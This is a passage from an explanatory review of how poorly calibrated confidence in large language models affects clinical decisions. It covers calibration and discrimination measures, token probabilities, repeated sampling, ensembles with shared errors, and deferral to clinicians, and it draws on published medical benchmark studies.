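# Ensembles, Deferral and Human Oversight as Remedies for Unreliable AI Confidence in Clinical Decisions

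## What does poorly calibrated confidence mean in a clinical decision, and what remedies are proposed?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to generate text, including answers to medical questions. Physicians can use such models to look up treatments, suggest diagnoses or test their own reasoning. The models sometimes give wrong answers in fluent, plausible prose, so researchers want each answer to come with a measure of how likely it is to be right, called the model's confidence. Confidence is poorly calibrated when it doesn't match how often the answers are right, for instance when only six in ten of the answers marked "90% sure" are correct. The two main remedies researchers have proposed are combining several answers or several models, and bringing in a clinician.

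*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) measured how well calibrated 12 models' confidence was. The researchers took 655 multiple-choice questions from official 2023 licensing examinations in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynecology, psychiatry, pediatrics and general surgery, and had GPT-4 reword each one twice without changing the clinical details, which gave 1,965 items. Two physicians compared a fifth of the reworded questions with the originals and found no change in clinical meaning. Each model had to choose an answer to every item and divide 100% of its confidence among the four options.

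Averaged over the 12 models, stated confidence was 76.1% when the answer was right and 74.4% when it was wrong. Weaker models tended to state higher confidence. Qwen2-7B, a small open model, got 46% of the questions right with a mean confidence of about 76%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o got 74% right with a mean confidence of 63%. Four models were slightly more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, but the difference was statistically significant only for Qwen2-7B. Omar and colleagues report that GPT-4o had the largest gap in favor of right answers, at 5.4 percentage points, although their table gives Meta's Llama-3-70B a gap of 5.9. They judged gaps of this size too small to set a confidence threshold that separates safe answers from unsafe ones.

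GPT-4o and its strongest rival in the test, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them several times, so the percentages can't be used to judge current systems. But the percentages do reveal a confusion about what "good confidence" means, and that confusion persists.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated probability and observed frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. To measure how far a system falls short, researchers sort its answers into groups with similar confidence, take the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average those differences, with larger groups counting for more. The result is the expected calibration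 error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *B*ₘ is one of the *M* groups, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence within that group. A perfect score is zero, and an error of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average. Newer models come closer to zero. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) found values from 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o on 2,000 medical questions.

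Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the score's absolute level. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

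A model's average confidence can match its accuracy even when its confidence scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones. In the 2025 test, Qwen2-72B answered 57.8% of the questions correctly with a mean confidence of 57.7%, but its mean confidence was 58.6% on right answers and 56.5% on wrong ones. If the scores roughly follow bell curves with the spreads that Omar and colleagues report, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.53. The same rough calculation gives about 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.57 for Llama-3-70B. Llama-3-70B has a wider gap between its averages than GPT-4o, but its scores also vary more, so the scores for right and wrong answers overlap more.

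### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose a model answers 100 clinical questions and gets 75 right. There are many ways to assign confidence to those answers, and two are enough to illustrate calibration.

Score A gives every answer 75% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, because 75 of the 100 answers are right, but it can't help a clinician find the 25 mistakes, because it doesn't show which answers are more doubtful. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, make the same point with a constant score of 0.6. Calibration methods used in practice could have the same flaw. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of confidence on medical image questions, warns that a method that does well at only one level of difficulty may simply be reproducing the test's average accuracy.

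Score B is 99% on 70 of the answers, of which 63 (90%) are right, and 95% on the other 30, of which only 12 (40%) are right. The score is far too confident, with an expected calibration error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.55, or about 0.23. Yet it ranks the answers fairly well. Of the 75 × 25 = 1,875 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer scores higher in 1,134 and ties in 657, which makes the AUROC 0.78. A hospital that used the score only to rank answers and sent every "95%" answer to a doctor would catch 18 of the 25 mistakes, though the doctor would also have to review 12 right answers.

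An engineer could then recalibrate score B by displaying 90% when the model's score is 99%, and 40% when it is 95%.

| | Score A (always 75%) | Score B (99% or 95%) | Score B relabelled (90% or 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Mistakes at the highest confidence level | 25 | 7 | 7 |

The relabelling brings the calibration error to zero and leaves the AUROC unchanged. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't substitute for a statement about calibration, as *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) notes in its review of medical calibration. The seven mistakes in the upper group also remain. A clinician now sees 90% beside them instead of 99%, which is more accurate, but nothing distinguishes them from the 63 right answers with the same label. Finding them takes further information from another answer, another model or a person.

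### What a threshold can buy

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. With a threshold between its two values, score B has a coverage of 70% and a selective risk of 10%, compared with an error rate of 25% if the model answers every case. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the whole trade-off with a curve that plots risk against coverage. They also point out that for this purpose a score only has to rank cases coherently, so its values need not be true probabilities.

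A model's confidence probably has to rank right answers above wrong ones much more reliably than it usually does. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only from about 0.95 upwards. The published values they reviewed for factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, including a best result of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions. The simulation covers short factual questions, so the exact losses may not carry over to a clinic, but the general shape of the trade-off should.

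Calibration still matters because doctors often act on absolute numbers. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two British scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which other researchers had compared in two million patients. The two ranked patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011. These scores estimate a patient's risk of disease, while a language model's confidence concerns whether its answer is right, but calibration matters for any number that a clinician takes at face value.

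*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about clinical images, recommends choosing a score for its discrimination when the score decides whether to withhold an answer, and for its calibration when a clinician will see the number. In its tests, the score with the best discrimination was among the worst calibrated for several models.

### Why a confident error is worse than a hesitant one

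When an AI system reports 99% confidence in a wrong answer, clinicians have no reason to make the checks that low confidence would prompt, such as ordering a test, calling a colleague or consulting the guideline. Omar and colleagues give the hypothetical examples of the wrong antibiotic for a resistant infection and a triage decision that draws attention away from a critical patient.

Some of the clearest evidence that confidence suppresses checking concerns doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) gave 248 family physicians in England two written cases each, one of chest pain and one of constipation. The physicians recorded a first diagnosis and their certainty from 0 to 10, and could then request up to seven further pieces of information. Each extra point of certainty was associated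 with about 8% fewer requests and about a third lower odds of changing the diagnosis. More certain physicians also rated the new information as stronger support for their diagnosis, although the researchers had written it to be neutral. These findings are correlational, because the researchers did not assign certainty at random, and they may not apply to confidence percentages reported by an AI.

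In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 participants answer yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. In one group, half of the engine's answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". These participants agreed with the engine less often and got more questions right than those who saw no hedging. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong, and presumably helped by making people more careful in general. Hedging reduced over-reliance on wrong answers but did not eliminate it. An impersonal wording ("There is uncertainty, but") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

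A reader's confidence in an answer depends on much more than a hedge or a percentage. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that people, mostly without expertise in the subject, overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and that longer explanations raised their confidence even when they were no more accurate. Citations can have a similar effect on specialists. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 dermatology physicians. Those who had first answered correctly kept their answer against wrong advice in 23 of 25 decisions when no citation seemed to support the advice, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. A more detailed display of uncertainty does not necessarily help either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio,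 Pan and Wang (2026) found that participants checked outside sources less when they were shown a separate uncertainty figure for each step of a model's reasoning.

Calibrating confidence is harder in real cases than in examinations because information is often missing. Confidence should fall as a case becomes less clear. However, *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and Islam, 2026) found that across 500 medical questions, accuracy fell as uncertainty rose but confidence did not fall with it, so confident errors became more common.

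### The two remedies

Omar and colleagues proposed human-in-the-loop protocols and ensemble methods. They tested neither, and they were frank about the weaknesses of both.

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person makes, checks or can overturn the decision. The idea predates today's language models. Guo and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a diagnostic network should pass control to human doctors when its confidence is low. That works only if the network's confidence is low when it is wrong, which was not true of the 12 models. If the clinician reviews everything instead, the concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when one's own information points against it. In the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 10 of the 57 studies described over-reliance, confirmation bias or automation bias. Omar and colleagues add that interfaces need careful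 design to prevent automation bias, and that clinicians who rely on the machine for long enough may lose some of their skill.

An ensemble combines answers from several different models. Omar and colleagues cite a review of disease prediction in which stacking, a method that combines multiple classifiers, was the most accurate in 19 of 23 cases. This is encouraging about accuracy but shows little about whether a combination of language models would flag its own mistakes. Running several models also takes more computing power and time, and even a short delay can matter in emergency triage.

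Their more serious doubt is that models may share the same miscalibration, so combining them could amplify false certainty. If three models all fail in the same way on the same 25 of the 100 cases above, their majority vote is wrong on all 25. Each of those votes is also unanimous, so anyone reading the result would see what looks like strong confirmation. Omar and colleagues concluded that both remedies would need extensive clinical trials and separate calibration curves for each model in each specialty.

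In practice the two proposals cover half a dozen designs:

- In self-consistency, one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer wins, with the share of answers that coincide serving as a confidence score.
- An ensemble puts the question to several different models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.
- In consultation between models, each model reads the others' analyses, or a summary of them, before giving its final answer.
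- Deferral passes a case to a clinician instead of giving the model's answer, either below a confidence threshold or by a rule that weighs the likely accuracy of both.
- With a clinician as reviewer, the model answers every case and a person approves the answer or overturns it.
- Independent aggregation collects the clinician's judgment and the model's before either has had sight of the other, and only then combines them.

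## How reliable are the confidence signals a single model can give?

Most of these designs depend on knowing which answers are doubtful, and the easiest source of that information is the model that gave the answer. A single model can provide three signals: the confidence it states, the probability it assigned to its answer while writing it, and the agreement among its answers when it is asked the same question several times. Stated confidence has usually been the least reliable of the three in medical tests, although it performed well in two of the newer models. None of these signals can reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

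### How each signal works

One sentence in the prompt is enough to get a model to state its confidence. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, had each model reply with only an answer letter and a number from 0 to 100. Boie and colleagues first had the model explain and choose its answer, then showed it the question and that answer and asked it to score the answer. In both cases the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its reply, and nothing in the procedure ties the number to a calculation of how likely the answer is to be right.

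Token probability comes from inside the model. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and turns the scores into probabilities. In a multiple-choice question the token that matters is the letter of the answer. If ℓₖ is the logit for option *k*, the probability of that option among *K* options is

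$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\ell_j}}$$

With logits of 5, 3, 1 and 1 for options A to D, A gets about 85% and B about 12%. Tahermazandarani and colleagues computed the probability this way, across the four options, while Bentegeac and colleagues used the letter's raw probability among all possible tokens because it is the easiest figure for a user to obtain. Free text is harder to score. An engineer can average the token probabilities in a written diagnosis, but the average mixes uncertainty about the disease with uncertainty about the wording.

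Sample agreement, the score that self-consistency produces, is useful only if the repeated answers can vary. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one, and at a temperature of zero the repeats come out nearly identical. The simplest score is the share of answers that match the most common one. A finer score is Shannon entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread:

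$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log_2 p(c)$$

Here *p*(*c*) is the share of samples that gave answer *c*. Entropy is zero when all the samples agree and grows as they scatter. Suppose a model answers a question about sudden breathlessness five times:

| Five sampled answers | Share of the most common answer | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism five times | 100% | 0 |
| Pulmonary embolism three times, pneumonia twice | 60% | 0.97 |
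| Pulmonary embolism three times, pneumonia once, pericarditis once | 60% | 1.37 |
| Five different diagnoses | 20% | 2.32 |

The two middle rows have the same majority share, but one has higher entropy because its minority answers are more scattered.

Written answers raise a further problem, because "pulmonary embolism", "PE" and "a clot in the lung artery" are three different strings with one meaning. If a program compared the strings, three such answers plus pneumonia and pericarditis would count as five different diagnoses, with an entropy of 2.32. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning before measuring their spread, which brings the figure down to 1.37. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, sampled five answers per question and used a second, smaller language model to decide which of them meant the same.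 They estimated how probable each group of meanings was by summing over the answers in it:

$$P(g) = \sum_{a \in g} P(a), \qquad P(a) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here *g* is a group, *a* is one sampled answer, *q* is the question and *w*ₜ is the *t*-th of the answer's *T* tokens. They then averaged −log *P*(*g*) over the groups. A user who sees only the text can instead put each group's share of the samples into the entropy formula. The result depends on the grouping, and in medicine two answers that differ by one word, such as "type 1" and "type 2", may call for different treatment.

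### Stated confidence against token probability

Bentegeac and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing examination. Typical stated confidence ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1-70b to 100 for GPT-3.5, mostly in multiples of five. The AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.52 and 0.68 (0.51 to 0.70 in the paper's detailed table). Token probability did better in all nine models, with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.87. When a model was wrong, its token probability was often spread over several answer letters even though its stated confidence was high.

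GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly, so about 110 of every 1,000 answers were wrong. At the best threshold for token probability, a doctor would have to review about 283 of the 1,000 answers, and 14 wrong answers would go unreviewed. At the best threshold for stated confidence, the doctor would have to review about 384, and 29 wrong answers would go unreviewed. Bentegeac and colleagues chose both thresholds on the same questions they used for the test, so the results would probably be somewhat worse on new questions.

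The best token-probability threshold for GPT-4o also rounds to 100%. An interface that displayed whole percentages could show "100%" or "99%" for answers on either side of it, although accuracy was 98% above the threshold and 66% below. Unless it is recalibrated, token probability is therefore better suited to sorting cases in the background than to being shown to clinicians. Both signals ranked answers better in the more accurate models. On the licensing examination of mainland China, the AUROC of token probability fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b, both small models, so the signal may be poorest for the less accurate models, where it is most needed.

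Zhang and colleagues tested 30 open models on ten non-clinical tasks to measure how closely a model's stated confidence follows its own probabilities, regardless of whether its answers are correct. On the classification tasks, the average correlation between the two across individual questions was only 0.135, where 1 would be a perfect match. Many models stated nearly the same high number every time, so their stated confidence barely distinguished one question from another. Stated confidence was also worse calibrated in instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests and are the kind used in chat products, than in the base versions (an expected calibration error of 0.287 against 0.191).

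Omar and colleagues found that stated confidence differed by under two percentage points between right and wrong answers, and larger surveys in medicine also find that it separates the two poorly. Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, tested 48 models on the 300 questions of a 2022 self-assessment examination for gastroenterologists. The best AUROC was 0.626, for OpenAI's o1-mini, and seven small models fell below the 0.5 expected from chance. The researchers also measured each question's difficulty by the share of human test-takers who had answered it correctly. In the six models they examined for this, accuracy fell as the questions got harder while confidence stayed roughly flat.

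The best-calibrated model in that test was o1-preview, with an expected calibration error of 0.10. It got 82% of the questions right and stated an average confidence of 9.15 out of 10. Yet its AUROC was 0.576, lower than GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4o was less accurate and worse calibrated. A nearly constant number can be well calibrated, like score A in the earlier example. Naderi and colleagues suspect that newer models may be better calibrated because they are more accurate.

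That possibility matters for the more recent results of Boie and colleagues, whose six models answered between 85% and 91% of 2,000 questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate but ranked fifth for calibration, so accuracy does not fully explain the differences in calibration. Calibration also varied by specialty, from an average error of 0.041 on skin questions to 0.141 on social and preventive medicine, although each specialty had only 100 questions. Boie and colleagues read an error of 0.10 as at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten decisions. That doesn't follow, because a model that always stated 90% confidence and was always right would have the same error. They did not report an AUROC, so it is unclear how well these models' confidence could distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

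A threshold on a model's stated confidence can miss almost all of its errors. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, four models answered 237 questions and rated their confidence. DeepSeek V3 got 35 wrong and rated its confidence at 8 or higher on 33 of them. Gemini 2.0 Pro did the same on 30 of its 32 wrong answers. A rule that sent every answer rated below 8 to a nurse or doctor would have caught only two of each model's mistakes.

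### What repeated sampling adds

In results from early 2024 on open-ended cases, where a model has to name the diagnosis or treatment itself, sample agreement usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence or token probability. The tests used 15 samples per question from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are now several generations old. The best version compared the answers' embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers, and reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.79, but it was badly calibrated because its raw scores clustered between 0.8 and 1.0. Having GPT-4 count how many answers agreed gave slightly lower AUROCs, 0.66 to 0.74, but scores closer to the real accuracy. Nearly all the signals worked better for diagnosis than for choosing a treatment.

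Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, repeated the comparison with newer systems. They took 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean teaching website and ran each one 20 times through GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and the older GPT-4o. The models saw the images along with the patient's age, sex and main complaint or history. Besides stated confidence and sample agreement, the researchers tried a hybrid score, which multiplies an answer's share of the samples by the average confidence stated for it. An answer that appears in 12 of 20 samples with an average confidence of 80% scores 48. The AUROCs were:

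| Model | Stated confidence, first answer | Majority share | Entropy-based agreement | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Sampling clearly helped only with Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5 the gain over a single stated confidence score was small, and for Claude 4.5 Sonnet the single score did slightly better. With only 94 cases, most of these values could be off by about 0.1 in either direction, so the order within a row means little except for Gemini. Han and colleagues also suspect that the first stated score did well partly by luck, because averaging the stated confidence over all samples that chose the majority answer gave lower AUROCs for both GPT-5 and Claude.

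For GPT-5, the majority share was worse calibrated than stated confidence, with an expected calibration error of 0.206 against 0.176. The error was 0.140 for the entropy-based score and 0.098 for the hybrid. Part of the hybrid's advantage may come from arithmetic, because a product of two percentages can't exceed either of them, so multiplying lowers overconfident scores whether or not the answer is right. The researchers devised the hybrid after seeing these data, and they call for testing it on other cases before clinical use.

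Sampling a model repeatedly is slow and expensive. One run of GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds and about 6,300 tokens per case, while 20 runs took about 29 minutes and 128,000 tokens. Running the samples in parallel would take less time but cost the same. Han and colleagues found that about ten runs were enough to stabilize the scores.

The newest models in these medical comparisons date from 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the results so far don't guarantee that their confidence will be lower on the mistakes they still make. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the four models in the ultrasound test, but its first stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

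### Why a model can repeat the same mistake every time

Repeated samples from one model come from the same training and the same probabilities, with some randomness in the choice of words, so they are not independent opinions. If the model assigns a wrong answer a probability of 90%, five samples will all give that answer 59% of the time, and it will win the majority vote 99% of the time. Agreement measures how strongly the model favours one answer, so a strongly favoured answer based on an outdated guideline looks the same as one based on a current guideline. Token probability has the same limit because it also measures how strongly the model favours an answer. These signals can catch errors only when the model's probability is spread across several answers.

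A model can be much more consistent than it is accurate. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions*, the models' answers were more than 98.4% consistent, yet the most accurate model, o1, was right only 84% of the time. It must therefore have repeated most of its mistakes. The gastroenterologists who answered the same questions were less accurate and agreed with one another only 43% of the time, but their disagreement would at least have shown an observer which questions were contentious.

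Han and colleagues saw the same pattern on the ultrasound cases. Each model usually gave the same answer when rerun, with agreement of 0.73 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Majority voting over 20 samples raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 49% to 55%, so some of its errors varied enough between samples for voting to correct them. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 74% to 72%. That drop was not statistically significant, but it fits the researchers' explanation that the model's wrong answers were consistent across runs.

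### When information is missing or the right answer isn't there

A doctor's first list of possibilities may omit the right one, unlike the options in a multiple-choice examination, which always include it. Tahermazandarani and colleagues altered their 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations in two ways to test how five models responded.

In one experiment, researchers left the questions intact but added warnings. In the strongest warning, they told the model that the information might be insufficient to diagnose with certainty and that it should answer cautiously if unsure. GPT-5's mean confidence fell from 80.9% without a warning to 79.8% with the strongest one, and GPT-4o's fell from 90.9% to 89.5%. The researchers interpret these small drops as a failure by the models to register uncertainty. That reading is harsh, because no information had been removed and accuracy hardly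 changed. A model that is right just as often has no good reason to state lower confidence.

The other experiment is more telling. The researchers removed the correct option and put "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" in its place, so that every other choice was wrong. The models chose the new option in only 16% to 38% of cases:

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Mean stated confidence | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
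|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 87% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% | nearly 100% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 69% | 19% |

The fifth model, LLaMA-3-8B, abstained least, in 16% of cases, but its other published figures contradict one another.

GPT-5 abstained much less often than GPT-4o but made less than half as many confident errors. About 75% of its wrong choices had a confidence of 80% or less, compared with about 30% of GPT-4o's. Its confidence fell even when it chose a wrong option instead of abstaining, so a confidence threshold would have stopped many answers that an instruction to abstain did not prevent. Still, it made confident errors on 19% of the altered questions, up from 3% of the original ones.

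The wording of the new option may have lowered the abstention rates. The question still contained all its clinical details, so a model that had worked out the right answer but did not find it on the list might not classify this as insufficient information. "None of the above" would have been more accurate. A harder test would remove a decisive laboratory result or symptom from the case, since such information can be missing on a ward.

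Token probability was not a reliable safeguard here. On the altered questions, it averaged 88% for GPT-4o, slightly above the stated confidence, and 91% for GPT-4o-mini. For Mistral-7B, it averaged 66%, while stated confidence was nearly 100%. One reason for the high averages may be that the formula divides probability only among the available options. If one wrong option looks much better than the others, it can get a high share without being plausible in itself.

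### Can a better prompt make the confidence more truthful?

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to change a model's confidence, and studies often report a rise in confidence as an improvement. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* (Dani, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) is a useful test of this because it also measured accuracy and calibration. The study gave 1,269 descriptions of epileptic seizures to eight older models, including GPT-4 and Mixtral-8×7B. Each model estimated how likely the seizure was to have begun in each of seven brain regions. The correct region was known because the patients' seizures had stopped after surgeons removed it.

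The researchers calculated confidence from the entropy of these likelihoods. The score ranged from 0, when the model spread its likelihoods evenly across the regions, to 1, when it put everything on one region. Because the model still writes the likelihoods as text, the score is a more detailed form of stated confidence, although the researchers present it as an alternative to asking the model for a subjective self-assessment.

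Adding a few solved examples to the prompt raised average confidence by about 14%, and adding an epilepsy specialist's worked reasoning raised it by 21%. Running each case five times and keeping the most typical response raised it by 35%. The median gains in the F1 score, an accuracy measure that accounts for both missed cases and false positives, were smaller (6.5%, 9.5% and 10%, respectively). The two scales differ, so we can't conclude from this comparison alone that the models became overconfident. Telling Mixtral that it was an expert epileptologist raised its confidence by 8% and its F1 score by 4.5%, while the same instruction raised GPT-4's confidence by 9% and its F1 score by almost 14%.

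The better prompts did improve calibration as measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome. But the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it can't show how much of the gain came from more truthful confidence. Reporting the AUROC before and after each change would have helped to settle this. The study supports the claim that good prompts made these models both more accurate and more confident, but not that their confidence became a better indicator of mistakes.

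The models also supported some correct answers poorly. A clinical expert reviewed 81 explanations from each of the two best models and rated 57% of GPT-4's and 30% of Mixtral's as fully correct. Citations were accurate 76% of the time for GPT-4 and 19% for Mixtral, and some correct predictions relied on invented knowledge. Neither the likelihoods nor their entropy would have shown a neurologist that the support was poor.

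Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of tone by placing praise, criticism or irrelevant text before the question. These cues could raise the model's stated confidence, but they did not bring it closer to the model's internal probability. Naderi and colleagues concede that their prompt may have encouraged overconfidence, since they had tuned it for accuracy and used it to tell the model to act as an expert. A team that changes a prompt would need to check both the calibration and the ranking of the new confidence scores on cases it has not used for tuning.

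### What users of closed systems can see

A clinician who types a question into a commercial chatbot normally sees only text, so the clinician can judge reliability only from the model's stated confidence and from asking again. According to Boie and colleagues, stated confidence has the advantage that it needs no access to the model's internals and anyone can read it. That probably explains why it remains so common in medical studies despite its poor record.

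Software developers who use a model through its programming interface sometimes get more confidence signals. In 2024, Bentegeac and colleagues could obtain token probabilities from OpenAI's models, but had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their interfaces did not supply them at the time. Access can also shrink with newer models, as Tahermazandarani and colleagues found when they got token probabilities for GPT-4o but not for GPT-5. Developers can still measure agreement between samples from any model they can query repeatedly, although they may not be able to change some settings. The three newest models in the ultrasound study did not allow changes to the temperature, so Han and colleagues ran every model at 1.

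Even if every company released the probabilities, the 2025 results might not apply to models that reason at length before answering. Bentegeac and colleagues made their models give the answer letter immediately, so its probability reflected the model's uncertainty about the question. If a model first writes a page of reasoning that ends in "so the answer must be B", the probability of the letter B will probably be close to 100%, even if the reasoning is weak.

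Naderi and colleagues describe a workaround that combines the stated confidence of a strong closed model with the token probabilities of a weaker open one. It has shown promise, but it can go wrong when the two models give very different answers. A hospital could also run an open model on its own computers, where its engineers can read every probability. In the test by Bentegeac and colleagues, the open Llama 3.1-70b reached an AUROC of 0.84 with token probability, close to GPT-4o's 0.87, and 96% of its answers above the best threshold were correct. However, about a third of its correct answers fell below the threshold and were withheld, compared with about a fifth for GPT-4o.

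## Does combining several models catch dangerous mistakes?

A second model can expose a mistake that the first one makes every time, unless it makes the same mistake. In most tests, an ensemble has been about as accurate as its best member. Disagreement among the members probably flags many of the remaining errors. But the members give the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance, and a clinician has little reason to question a unanimous answer.

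### Majority votes, weighted votes and stacking

In a majority vote among three models, two matching answers decide the result. If all three differ, the program needs another rule, such as passing the case to a clinician.

A majority vote counts every model equally, so weak models can outvote a strong one. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right only 86.8% of the time, and a hospital would do better with the strongest model alone.

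Accuracy-weighted voting is meant to prevent this. A developer measures each model's accuracy, *p*, on cases with known answers and turns it into a weight. For a new case, the program adds up the weights behind each answer and picks the answer with the largest total. For yes-or-no questions with independent errors, the best weight is the logarithm of the odds that the model is right:

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

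The 90% model gets a weight of 2.20 and each 70% model gets 0.85. The two weaker models have a combined weight of only 1.69, so the vote always matches the strong model and is right 90% of the time. With a third 70% model, the weaker models would have a combined weight of 2.54 and would outvote the strong one whenever all three agreed on a different answer.

Stacking combines the members' answers with a second, usually simple, model instead of a fixed formula. The developer collects the members' answers on training cases, fits the second model to predict the right answer from them, and tests it on new cases. The second model can learn, for example, that two members tend to err together, and count their agreement as little more than one vote. But when all the members give the same answer, no rule that uses only their answers can distinguish a shared mistake from a correct answer.

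### What shared errors do to a vote

If three models are each right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If three independent models are each right 80% of the time, the majority will be right 89.6% of the time: 51.2% when all three are right plus 38.4% when exactly two are. Five such models would reach 94.2%. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority's accuracy keeps rising towards 100% as more independent voters join, provided each is right more than half the time.

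Real models' errors are not independent. To see how this weakens an ensemble, suppose all three models are wrong on some yes-or-no questions, while their errors on the other questions remain independent. Each model is still right on 80% of the questions overall.

| Share of trap questions | Majority is right | All three are wrong | Unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
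| 5% | 88.6% | 5.4% | 8.7% |
| 10% | 86.9% | 10.1% | 13.8% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

When 5% of the questions are traps, the majority vote's accuracy falls by only one percentage point, but the share of questions that all three models get wrong rises almost sevenfold. A study that reported only accuracy would barely show the change.

### A radiology test with labels for harmful answers

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested voting on 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. Before they ran any model, a radiologist labelled all 865 answer options by the harm they could do. The 289 "high-risk" options were those that could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if acted on. In one question about a newborn with an underdeveloped right lung, the correct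 answer is scimitar syndrome, a malformation of the lung and its veins. Pulmonary sequestration is a high-risk answer because it would call for a different operation. Another wrong option, an overlapping condition, would not change the treatment.

These labels depend partly on who assigns them. A second radiologist agreed with the first on only 60% of the high-risk labels and marked 69% of the options as high-risk, compared with 33% for the first. The absolute rates of harmful error are therefore uncertain, but comparisons between a vote and the individual models in it are more reliable because they use the same labels.

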